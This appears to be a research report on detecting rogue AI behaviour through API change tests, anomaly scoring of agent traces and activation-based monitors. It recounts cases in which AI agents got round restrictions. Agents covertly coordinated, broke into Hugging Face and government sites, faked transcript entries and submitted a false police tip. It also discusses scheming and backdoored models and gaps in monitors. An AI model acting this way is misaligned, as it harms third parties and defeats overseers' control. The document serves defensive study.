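The method works only where border inputs exist. Chauvin and colleagues tested 131 commercial endpoints with 1,000 prompts each and found at least one border input on 73% of them. The share rose to 78% when they used 2,000 prompts and spent more on models that reason before they answer. All 131 endpoints were inexpensive, so the figure may not hold for the most capable models. Two endpoints hid the model's reasoning, so the first token was not visible.

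In an earlier trial, the researchers monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. They counted a change only if the score stayed low for at least four days and then high for at least four. Eight endpoints met this condition. One of the changes matches an entry in the public changelog of Together AI, a company that hosts open-weight models. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to an entirely different model with 14 billion parameters. This match is good evidence that the method detects real changes, although replacing the whole model is the easiest kind of change to detect. The other seven changes have no such direct confirmation.

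The four methods differ mainly in what a tester must have:

| Method | What the API must provide | What the tester compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Text | Earlier answers, or a copy of an open-weight model |
| Rank-based uniformity test | Text, one answer per prompt | A local copy of the model, with its probabilities |
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities for one token | Earlier log-probabilities |
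| Border Input Tracking | The first token, at temperature zero or close to it | Earlier first tokens |

### Brief, partial and hidden changes

The incidents of 2025 would have been hard for any of these tests to detect. The July update to Grok lasted 16 hours, so a daily check could have missed it, and a rule that waits four days would have missed it. An hourly check would have had a better chance, but xAI had changed the prompt of the chatbot on X, and a customer testing the company's API might have been querying a model without that prompt. Users of X noticed the problem by reading the answers.

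Anthropic's routing bug is a better case for automated testing, since people had trouble telling the early complaints from ordinary variation in feedback. A check that sends five prompts three times each makes 15 requests. If the bug had affected requests independently, the chance that at least one of the 15 went to the wrong server would have been 11% when the bug affected 0.8% of traffic, and 93% when it affected 16% at its peak. But one odd answer among 15 would rarely cross a sensible threshold. In fact, the routing was "sticky", so some customers repeatedly got the wrong server while others never did, and a tester with one account could have seen the fault constantly or not at all.

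A provider could also hide a change. Single-letter prompts are easy to recognise, so a provider could answer them with stored responses from the old model or send them to that model. Chauvin and colleagues consider this risky for a provider's reputation, because other queries might expose the inconsistency. Ordinary technical limits can also rule out one-token requests. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter.

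### What a detected change means

An alarm from one of these tests is evidence that the distribution of answers has changed, but many harmless things can change it. On one endpoint that Chauvin and colleagues tracked, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software splits text into tokens. An alarm about that endpoint would be correct but irrelevant to detecting rogue behaviour.

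*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to audit resellers by asking a model to choose from short lists of options, such as letters, numbers or colours. The audit asks five such questions 50 times each and compares the choices with stored ones from a trusted source. It clearly separated 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, for less than five cents per audit. But it also raised false alarms when the model was the same and only its settings differed. Even mild instructions, such as a request for lowercase answers, led to DeepSeek Flash being flagged in at least 99% of audits. Claude was flagged in at most 31% of audits after minor changes.

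A tester can sometimes also identify the new model. In simulations, Miao and colleagues picked the right substitute out of 15 candidates 99.9% of the time with ten answers per question. The method works only if the substitute is one of the candidates, and it would not explain a change to the system prompt or a new round of training. The provider could usually explain the change but may not want to. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four companies about suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details. Together AI's changelog was informative because it listed both the old and the new model.

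For early warning, the most useful property of these tests is that they can detect a dangerous change without provoking the dangerous behaviour. Suppose an attacker fine-tunes a deployed model to insert a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only with a particular trigger. A tester is very unlikely to hit on the trigger by querying the model. But fine-tuning usually alters weights throughout the model, so it may also disturb a near-tie on an unrelated prompt. The results for single steps of fine-tuning make this plausible, although the benchmark used ordinary conversations for fine-tuning and included no backdoors. The tests also would not distinguish a backdoor from a routine update.

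If the backdoor was already there when the tester collected the baseline, or the model was already misaligned, there is no change to detect. Filan and Xu's imaginary system, which checks the date and turns against people on day 50, has the same weights on day 50 as on day 49. If the test prompt is just the letter "x", with no date, the first token of the answer will be the same too.

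## Detecting anomalies in what agents do

An agent that turns against people on day 50 has to act that day, and its actions leave a record. The log of an agent's session is called a trace, and it contains the prompts, tool calls, results and sometimes the model's reasoning. Companies that run agents often already keep traces to find bugs. Before a monitor can look for anomalies in a trace, it has to turn the trace into numbers, called features.

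### Turning a trace into a score

Some common features, with a bad and an innocent reason for a high value:

| Feature | How a monitor measures it | Possible rogue cause | Possible harmless cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool mix | Share of calls that go to each tool | The agent is doing a different job from the one it got | A new type of task |
| Call rate | Calls per minute | Bulk copying of data | A large batch job |
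| Arguments | Rare commands, file paths outside the project | A search for passwords | An unfamiliar codebase |
| Retries after a refusal | New attempts after an error or a denied permission | The agent is working around a restriction | An unreliable server |
| Network destinations | Addresses that similar agents have never contacted | Data is leaving the company | Web research |
| Cost | Tokens and computing time | The agent won't give up on an impossible task | A hard problem |

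The tool mix needs a formula, because it consists of several shares. If p_i is the usual share of calls to tool i and q_i is its share in the new session, a standard measure of the difference is:

mix score = Σ q_i ln(q_i / p_i)

Suppose a coding agent's calls are normally 70% file reads, 29% file edits and 1% shell commands. A session with 60% reads, 39% edits and 1% shell commands scores 0.02. A session with 40% reads, 20% edits and 40% shell commands scores 1.18, almost entirely because of the shell commands.

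The monitor then has to combine the features. Adding them up would count some of the same information twice, since a long session has more calls and also costs more. The Mahalanobis distance, D, corrects for this. For two features that lie z₁ and z₂ standard deviations from their averages and have a correlation of ρ, it is:

D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose the correlation between calls and cost is 0.9. A session two standard deviations above average on both has a D of about 2, which is unremarkable for a long session. A session two standard deviations above average on cost but two below on calls has a D of about 9. That agent used a lot of computing for very few actions, which neither feature would have shown by itself.

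Some failures leave all the features normal. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how to run and maintain agents, points out that an agent can finish a job with no visible error and still have failed, for instance because it ended an investigation too early. The survey describes conventional log analysis as inadequate for planning mistakes, where each call may succeed although the plan is wrong.

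### Choosing the baseline

An agent's own history is the closest comparison, but a new agent has none. A baseline for a role, such as all agents that answer customer emails, has more data behind it but treats different agents as if they were alike. A monitor can blend the two:

baseline = (n × own average + k × role average) / (n + k)

Here n is the number of sessions the agent has completed, and k sets how much weight the role average gets. Suppose the role average is 8 calls per session and k is 20. A new agent that averages 20 calls over its first 5 sessions gets a baseline of 10.4, so its sessions still look unusually long. After 200 sessions at that rate, its baseline is 18.9 and its sessions look normal, even if they are harmful.

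The deployment matters as much as the role. OpenAI's technical report on the attack on Hugging Face describes a test of how readily OpenAI's models compromise computer systems outside their task. The rate of compromise could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with ChatGPT's software and system prompt. A baseline from ChatGPT would therefore be a poor guide to the same model's behavior in a research environment.

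A more precise baseline also takes the task into account. The anomaly score −ln p(x) becomes −ln p(x | task), where p(x | task) is the probability of x in sessions with that kind of task. Suppose an agent deletes a database in 1 of 10,000 sessions overall, in 1 of 5 clean-up jobs and in 1 of a million routine bug fixes. The deletion would score 9.2 if the task is ignored, 1.6 in a clean-up job and 13.8 in a bug fix. But if the task is to hack into a computer, almost any intrusion will score low.

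### Why baselines for human staff fit badly

Many companies already have security software that models the normal behavior of their employees. It typically tracks when and where people log in, which files they open and how much they download, and compares each person with their own past and with their colleagues. Unlike employees, agents have no regular working hours or home location. Bollinger and colleagues list round-the-clock activity at a faster-than-human pace as a possible sign of a rogue system, but they give it a low value because it is easy to mimic. Legitimate agents also work this way.

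A staff account normally belongs to one person, but many of OpenAI's research agents shared a single credential for Artifactory, the software repository from which they installed packages. A baseline for that account would have averaged over all of them, so one agent's odd behaviour would hardly have changed it.

Agents also switch between types of work faster than people do. An agent may repair a website in one session and analyse medical statistics in the next, so its activity over the past month is a poor guide to what it should be doing today. Updating its profile once a day may also be too slow. In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents went from running code on one machine to having administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

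### Google's detector

Google has built a detector specifically for agents, which was in private preview in September 2026. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers:

1. Small statistical and machine-learning models scan all the traffic and pick out unusual sessions.
2. A language model reads those sessions, decides whether each one is a threat and explains its verdict in plain language.
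3. If a case needs a closer look, a further analysis goes through individual tool calls and the history of their parameters.

Only the first layer is anomaly detection in the strict sense. The second is closer to a targeted detector, because it looks for known kinds of threat, including tool misuse, abuse of privileges, failures that spread between agents, and "rogue agents" that abandon their role or bypass their guardrails. Most of the categories come from a list by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance.

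Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* gives the example of a user who asks an inventory agent to show 100 items at a time. The agent calls its list_inventory tool repeatedly, starting further down each time, until it has retrieved the entire catalogue. No call produces an error or breaks an explicit rule. The first layer flags the session for its volume and repetition, and the second classifies the pattern as systematic scraping. The system reports "resource exhaustion" with critical severity and a probability of 95%, and recommends limiting or blocking the tool for that user.

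The example illustrates the method well, but it doesn't show a rogue agent, since the agent seems to have done what the user asked. The suspicious party is the user, who might be a competitor copying the catalogue or an employee doing a stocktake, and the pattern of calls wouldn't distinguish between the two.

Google Cloud and Help Net Security give no detection rate or false-positive rate. The 95% is the system's confidence in one finding. Without error rates, a customer cannot tell how often such findings are correct when real cases are rare.

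A rogue session that looks statistically ordinary never reaches the language model. The analysis also runs outside the agent's live work to avoid slowing it down. An application can retrieve the findings and block later tool calls, though in the example much of the catalogue may be gone by then. The detector covers only agents that run on Google's platform, use its development kit and log their full prompts and answers, and the operator has to switch it on.

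### The attack on Hugging Face

The incidents of 2026 allow a rough test of whether anomaly detection would have helped. In the largest one, the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI's existing security tools raised three alarms:

| Date | What set off the alarm | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A sweep of network ports, which shows an intruder which services are open to connections | Traced it to agents in a hacking test that were using Artifactory as a message board, and let the test continue |
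| 5 July | Artifactory had crashed under the agents' traffic | Found that agents had gained administrator access, rebuilt Artifactory and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual calls to services that control identity and access | Stopped the tests and, on 20 July, linked the agents to the attack |

The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. The first alarm came two weeks before the break-in, and the alarm that led OpenAI to its own agents came six days after it ended. Even earlier, around 26 May, an internal team had noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission.

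The statistical alarm fired, but people misinterpreted it. OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not recognize the message board's significance. The setting may also have contributed, although this is an inference. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into software, and in such a test a port sweep can look like part of the assignment.

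OpenAI has since changed its rule for the most severe alerts. Staff on call should now pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule would probably have stopped the test on 27 June if the port sweep had counted as severe, but it will also interrupt some harmless work.

Compute use would have been another useful feature. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the message board. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. A monitor that flagged agents for working unusually long without progress would plausibly have caught many of the participants, along with other agents that were stuck but had not joined.

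The incident also casts doubt on the trace itself. METR found that agents had developed a way to appear to run one command while running another, and that more than 7% of the transcripts it examined contained such false entries. In one, an agent appeared to run a command that should have made it wait, but the result came back immediately. All the examples METR saw were small, obvious trials of the technique. OpenAI says that no tampering affected the logs its monitors rely on. Still, the technique is a reason to prefer measurements from the machine itself, such as those *AgentSpy* describes.

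### Government websites

In September 2026 OpenAI admitted that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation. Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) describes the main case, from June. A research model was looking up how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. When it had trouble getting the figures, it broke into a Medicare statistics service, examined source code and accessed internal files and credentials. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen individual patients' records. In its review, OpenAI also found activity at three other agencies.

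OpenAI found the activity in mid-August, around two months later, when the Hugging Face attack led it to review old training and evaluation work. No alarm had led to the discovery. Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, report that Australian officials heard about the breaches almost three months after they happened.

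We can only infer whether a statistical alarm would have fired. A government statistics site is a normal destination for this kind of research task, so a monitor of network addresses probably would not have raised an alarm. The arguments of the calls should have looked more unusual, because few agents looking up health spending go on to read a server's source code and collect credentials after their first requests fail. A monitor that combined retries with unusual arguments would plausibly have raised an alarm if its baseline came from research tasks and not from hacking tests.

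### The false police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers four kinds of behaviour: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, getting around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

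The best-known case began on 18 July, when Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it submitted a tip written as if by someone who remembered seeing a person matching the description, although the page described no suspect. Claude's instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but not submitting forms, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing that Claude was producing sample content, not trying to deceive anyone.

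Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that the police did not know about it until the company told them on 7 October. The police then found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and called the delay "unacceptable". The website's spam handling is the only system known to have flagged the tip at the time, and it could not detect that an AI had written it.

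A statistical alarm would probably not have fired here, though this is again an inference. The agent visited random pages, so a new destination would not have stood out. Filling in forms was a natural part of the assignment, and one more submission would not have changed the call rate or the cost. The submission was harmful because of the meaning of the page and the text, so a monitor could have caught it only by reading them or by applying a rule against contacting the police.

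Other cases in Anthropic's report look easier to detect. In one, Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in a script on the server and used it to run its own commands there. Commands hidden in a request to a calculation tool are rare, so a monitor that checks arguments would plausibly have flagged them. The first uses of the link shorteners would also have stood out, but several models adopted the trick, so it could have become normal under a baseline that kept updating.

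Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The first stage looked for simple signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) to Claude for review. The scan found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about, or one per 2.3 million transcripts reviewed, and no others as severe.

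The simple first stage worked because the four incidents came from tests in which Claude was supposed to have no internet access, so any access was anomalous. The scan's success is weaker evidence of how little it would miss, because Anthropic designed it after finding all four cases. An earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of them, from January 2026, because the search for relevant transcripts was incomplete.

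Anthropic has since added a real-time classifier, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It can therefore stop even a first harmful act, but only if the act is of a kind Anthropic has specified.

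### Signals across many agents

Some of the clearest evidence in the Hugging Face case came from interactions between agents. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them, and the roughly 1,200 on the message board together posted an average of more than 500 messages and files an hour, or only about 60 per agent over five days. They wrote many of the messages as directory names. An agent that is only installing packages has little reason to create directories, so counting new directories would plausibly have exposed the board within hours. By then, more than 50 agents had already exchanged over a thousand messages.

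A monitor can also look for coincidences across agents. One agent contacting a new web address means almost nothing, but several isolated agents are unlikely to contact the same obscure address by chance. Suppose 1,000 isolated agents are running and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of contacting a particular address. On average, 0.1 agents will contact it, and the chance that five or more do so independently is about 1 in 13 million. Even if the monitor checks 10,000 such addresses, its chance of a false alarm is only about 1 in 1,300.

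The weak point is the assumption of independence, because agents with the same task often pursue the same goal without any contact. In May, two of OpenAI's agents in one training experiment separately searched for the same missing protein file. A group-level monitor therefore has to compare each agent with others on the same task, or look for direct evidence of communication, such as one agent reading what another has written.

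The pattern of contacts between agents can also be evidence. One agent acted as a coordinator on the board and sent roughly 10% of all assignments while it was active. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work traceable to this coordinator. Such a hub would be a striking anomaly among agents that should be isolated.

Communication also let the agents divide up the attack. One agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them for others to use. On 19 July, agents running a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's cache, and used it to give themselves administrator access. A monitor that examines each session separately would miss the connection between them. Checking whether an agent is using a credential that nobody issued to it would be useful in such cases, though this is untested.

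Wang and colleagues treat anomalies between agents as a separate category. It includes "message storms", in which agents exchange so many messages that they exhaust the system's resources. The alarm of 5 July was about a very similar problem, but a server crash triggered it rather than any measure of who was communicating with whom.

### Watching from outside

Outsiders can sometimes find what a developer has not made public. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers. They reconstructed deleted pages from the edit history. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) notes that the site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. With a baseline of about two edits a year, an alarm on the wiki's edit rate would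 have gone off almost immediately, but a dormant site is unlikely to have one.

According to The Next Web, the campaign lasted two months. The alarm of 19 July started OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack, so The Next Web goes too far in concluding that automated detection had never found an agent breakout at OpenAI or Anthropic. But the public learned what had happened in the wiki, Australian and Philadelphia cases only long afterwards. No US law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents, according to Fortune (2026). The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when.

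In June 2026, Bollinger and colleagues examined how far open-source intelligence, the analysis of publicly available information, could detect a loss of control. Drawing on 14 expert interviews, they listed 12 observable traces and rated each for feasibility and value. Only two rated high on both. One is transcripts in which users report manipulative or disobedient behaviour. The other combines "over-thoroughness", where a system does far more than its task requires, with the use of sophisticated methods for a trivial goal.

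The later incidents fit the second description well. An agent broke into a Medicare service to look up spending on skin medicines, and hundreds of agents attacked a company largely to learn how a test was scored. But the agents' goals were in their prompts and reasoning, which outsiders could not see. The operators of the Medicare service could at most have seen a skilled intrusion, which by itself looks like a human hacker's work. The feasibility rating therefore seems too optimistic for cases where the observer doesn't know the task.

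Bollinger and colleagues also recommend watching network traffic to the few cloud providers that run advanced models, since an escaped agent would need one of them for every step of its reasoning. They call this the most reliable detection point currently available. Such monitoring would probably have revealed little in July, because the agents were running on OpenAI's own systems and did not need an outside provider. Comparing evidence between organisations was more productive. OpenAI and Hugging Face established that they were investigating the same attack when they found the same stolen credentials and third-party account in their records.

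The study's framework had not been tested on real incidents, and Bollinger and colleagues do not expect that public information alone would be enough to detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. They also expect fewer opportunities for detection as more agents run on local machines.

Scattered observations still need a common scale if officials are to act on them. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, adapt one from the warning systems of intelligence agencies:

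- Level 0 is normal operation, with none of their seven indicators observed anywhere.
- Level 1 means that indicators have appeared only in research or controlled evaluations.
- Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings about the same indicator.
- Level 3 requires consistent patterns across different deployments.
- Level 4 involves widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, evidence of strategic concealment, and measurable harm.
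- Level 5 means that control has fundamentally failed and corrective measures do not work.

The Hugging Face attack is hard to place on this scale. It happened during a controlled evaluation, which suggests level 1, but the agents acquired resources without permission, coordinated in ways that escaped human control, tried to falsify their transcripts and compromised a real company's systems, which all suggest level 4. The scale doesn't account for tests that affect systems outside the test. It also gives no numerical thresholds for terms such as "widespread", so two analysts with the same evidence could reasonably issue different warnings.

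## Detecting anomalies in a model's internal signals

A trace records what an agent did, but agents can produce the same result for different reasons. A coding agent can pass its tests by fixing the bug or by writing code that recognises the test cases. Test results alone don't distinguish the two, but the model may compute these solutions in quite different ways, and a monitor with white-box access can look for that difference in the activations.

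### Unusual reasons for ordinary outputs

Paul Christiano and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed this approach in 2022 under the name mechanistic anomaly detection. Its aim is to flag outputs that a model produced for unusual reasons, even if nobody knows what those reasons are. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* explains the idea with a diamond in a vault. (ELK is short for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it has worked out internally.)

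Cameras watch a diamond in a vault, and an AI model predicts very accurately what they will show over the next hour. The owner wants to know whether the diamond will stay in the vault, but the model predicts only whether it will appear to. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, or tampers with the cameras, the predicted images look the same as if nothing had happened.

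ARC's proposal has two steps:

1. Take a set of cases in which the diamond appeared on camera and really was in the vault. Find out what it is about the model's weights that makes it predict the same image from one frame to the next. Here the normal reason is that the cameras pick up light from a stable object.
2. When the model predicts a diamond in a new case, check whether the normal reason still explains the prediction. After a swap it does not, because the object in front of the cameras has changed.

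The owner only has to notice that the usual explanation has failed, without foreseeing the trick or working out how the thief did it.

ARC is interested in detecting inputs that a model processes in an unusual way, even if the inputs themselves look ordinary. Standard anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, so it could miss these cases and flag strange prompts that the model processes routinely.

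ARC hopes that the method could also catch a model that only pretends to cooperate. In its example, a model whose goal is to maximize paperclips predicts videos accurately during training because it has concluded that it must do so to survive. After deployment, it deliberately gives false predictions to help a robot rebellion. The same parts of the network produce both kinds of answer, so checking for activity in unfamiliar parts would not reveal the deception. But the source of variation in the answers changes from the model's beliefs about the world during training to its strategy after deployment. If a detector could identify this change, the operator could shut the model down and retrain it on the case in question. ARC adds that in some high-stakes situations even this might be too late.

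The weak point was that ARC did not yet have an adequate definition of a "reason", or explanation, for a model's behaviour, and it considered finding one a major goal. Most experiments since then have used an easier substitute. They measure how unusual the model's activations are, assuming that unusual reasons produce unusual activations.

### Measuring the distance

At each layer, a language model represents its input as a list of numbers, called activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, the list has 4,096 entries. A detector collects these lists for a trusted set of inputs and measures how far a new list lies from them. Straight-line distance works badly because some activations naturally vary much more than others.

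The Mahalanobis distance, which can combine the features of a trace, also works for activations. Its general form is:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the new list of activations and μ is the average list for the trusted set. Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each activation varies and which ones vary together.

Suppose a model had only two activations, uncorrelated and each with a mean of 0, with variances of 4 and 0.25. For the point (3, 0), D² is 9/4, so D is 1.5. For the point (0, 1.5), D² is 2.25/0.25, so D is 3. Although (0, 1.5) is half as far from the mean in a straight line, it is twice as anomalous because the second activation varies much less than the first. If the trusted activations follow a bell curve in every direction, D²/2 equals the anomaly score −ln p(x) apart from a constant.

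With 4,096 activations, the covariance matrix Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and a trusted set of a few hundred prompts is far too small to estimate them all. So researchers usually pull the estimate towards a simpler matrix or use only the directions in which the activations vary most.

The Mahalanobis distance also assumes that normal behaviour forms a single cloud around one average. Suppose an activation is always close to −5 for questions about code and close to 5 for questions about cooking, and the trusted set contains equal numbers of each. The mean is then about 0, so a new value of 0 would look normal even though no trusted prompt produced a value near it. The local outlier factor avoids this by comparing the new point with its nearest neighbours in the trusted set. The score is high if those neighbours are much closer to one another than the new point is to them.

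Some detectors first run the activations through a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that converts each list of activations into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts. One simple anomaly score is the number of features that are active for the new prompt but were never active in the trusted set.

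### Alice and Bob

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested all these scores on models with a known quirk. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, an open-weight model of similar size, on sets of questions about arithmetic, cities, science and other subjects. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice, and to follow a faulty rule, which gives the right answer to only some questions, when it contained the name Bob. The detector had to flag when a model was following the faulty rule.

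In an earlier version of the experiment, every normal prompt contained the name Alice, so a detector could do well just by detecting that the name was missing. Johnston and colleagues therefore gave each character 16 different names. With one exception, this made detection harder, or at least no easier, on every task.

The trusted set contained only Alice's answers to the easiest quarter of the questions, under four of her names. The test set contained both characters' answers to the hardest quarter, under twelve names the detector had not seen. A good detector therefore had to accept new names and harder questions as normal and flag only the switch to Bob's rule.

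The Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama. The local outlier factor did slightly better, at 0.846 and 0.762. These results are well above chance, but far too weak for either method to serve as an alarm by itself. If the scores for normal and bad cases followed bell curves of the same width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.816 would catch only about 3.5% of bad cases at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

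The averages hide very large differences between tasks. For some of the tasks, the AUROC was as follows, both on average over all the detectors and for the best one:

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
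| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

The best detectors were near-perfect on arithmetic, but detection was close to chance on several of Llama's other tasks. The best figures overstate how well the method would work in practice, because an operator would have to choose a detector before knowing which cases were bad.

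Llama's poor results on the hemisphere, implication and science tasks are not really detector failures, because Llama never properly learned to behave differently for Bob on those tasks and there was no quirk to detect. But it did learn the quirk for city populations and sentiment, and most detectors still missed it. The population task was unusually hard because the correct answer was always "true" for Alice's easy questions and never for her hard ones, so even her normal test cases looked different from the trusted set. That does not fully explain the misses, since the detectors worked on Mistral despite the same problem.

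Johnston and colleagues found a better explanation in how far apart the two characters' activations were. They measured this class separation as:

S = |μ_A − μ_B|² / tr(Σ)

Here μ_A and μ_B are the average activations for Alice's and Bob's prompts, and tr(Σ) is the total variance of all the test activations. When S is 0.01, the two averages are a tenth as far apart as a typical prompt's activations are from the overall average. No detector performed well when S was below 0.01, and few performed badly when it was above 0.1.

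This result is discouraging for anyone who wants to detect an unknown problem, because an operator cannot calculate S in advance without examples of the bad behaviour. The model's answers don't help much either. EleutherAI, the research group behind the experiments, found only a weak relationship between the separation of the activations and the separation of the outputs. A model's answers can therefore change substantially while its average activations change little.

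EleutherAI reports that more elaborate, mechanistic methods did not consistently beat detectors that look only at activations. Scores based on sparse autoencoders were almost perfectly correlated with the plain Mahalanobis distance (r = 0.99). Attribution patching, which estimates how much the answer would change if some part of the network had behaved differently, is closer to ARC's idea of looking for reasons. It worked substantially better than activation-based detectors on Llama's sentiment task.

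The detectors did better when they could use the whole unlabeled test set at once. The best method of this kind had an average AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. A company could use it to search through last month's sessions, but an early warning has to work on the first bad case. EleutherAI has since made its work on mechanistic anomaly detection a lower priority.

### Harmful prompts and misaligned conversations

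Later research has had somewhat more success with sparse autoencoders. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) builds on the observation that similar prompts tend to activate the same few features. Its detector sorts safe prompts into clusters and keeps only the most frequently active features, about 1 to 2% of the total. It then scores a new prompt by its distance from the nearest cluster on those features. Like the local outlier factor, it compares each case with similar ones rather than with one overall average.

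This detector separated safe from unsafe inputs on Llama 3 8B with an AUROC of 0.937, against 0.913 for the Mahalanobis distance. It also did better on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b (0.900 against 0.843), but the Mahalanobis distance did better on Google's Gemma 4 26B (0.901 against 0.856). A simple classifier trained on labelled unsafe examples reached at least 0.97 on all six models in the study, so having such examples was still a large advantage.

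Detecting unsafe inputs is also only loosely related to detecting misalignment. A detector of unsafe inputs could flag a dangerous request that the model rightly refuses, and miss an ordinary request that a misaligned model answers by pursuing its own plan.

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, come closer to the problem by testing conversations in which the assistant itself misbehaves. They trained guard models, which are classifiers that read a conversation and judge whether it is safe, on a deliberately restricted set of examples. They then tested them on seven kinds of failure that the training set left out. To catch what a guard model missed, they added an anomaly score:

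combined score = guard score + λ × anomaly score

The weight λ was as large as it could be without reducing the detection of familiar failures. The anomaly score was the Mahalanobis distance from the activations for safe training conversations. At a false-positive rate of 1%, adding it raised average detection from 38.8% to 44.8%, in tests with a guard model based on Google's Gemma 2 9B:

| Failure | Guard model alone | With Mahalanobis distance |
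|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) | 46.3% | 64.7% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% |
| Hiding the use of a tool | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Lying about a missing tool or a failed call | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| Writing insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% |

The improvement is real but does little to catch the failures that the guard model almost always missed. In the scheming cases, the assistant wrote in its reasoning that it might be under test and planned to cause harm later, so the text contained strong evidence of scheming. A model that schemed without writing it down would be harder to detect.

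The false-positive rate of 1% also holds only for conversations like those in the training set. When Feng and colleagues translated harmless conversations into Swahili, the combined monitor flagged 98.4% of them. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the trusted set reduced this to 7.6% without lowering the detection of misaligned conversations. This kind of false alarm takes little data to fix once someone has recognised it, but a company with users worldwide would have many such gaps to find.

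The activations in this study came from the guard model, not the model in the conversation. An operator could therefore use the method to monitor a closed model, as long as the operator can read the text and run its own guard model. However, the method would not provide direct evidence of how the monitored model arrived at its answer.

### Agents that receive false information

The detector in *When Agents Go Rogue* reads the activations of the agents themselves. It was built for groups of agents that work on a task together, some of which an attacker has compromised through a prompt, a tool's output or the agent's memory. After scaling all the activations to the same length, it measures the angle between an agent's activations and the average for harmless runs:

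score = 1 − cos(agent's activations, normal average)

An agent whose activations point in the normal direction scores close to 0, and the detector flags any agent that scores above roughly 0.12. Across five kinds of test, it caught 92 to 95% of compromised agents and falsely flagged 4 to 7% of uncompromised ones. About 50 harmless runs were enough for a good baseline. The check took around 3 milliseconds per response, a tiny fraction of the time the model needed to write it.

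These results are much better than those for Alice and Bob, but the task was also easier. The researchers used labelled attacks to help choose the threshold, so the detector did not rely on normal behaviour alone. The attacks also came from outside and left something unusual in the agent's input. In the paper's example of a memory attack, the compromised agents have a different system prompt, which tells them to convince the others of their answer. The detector may have partly picked up this difference in instructions, much as the earlier detectors of Bob had picked up his name.

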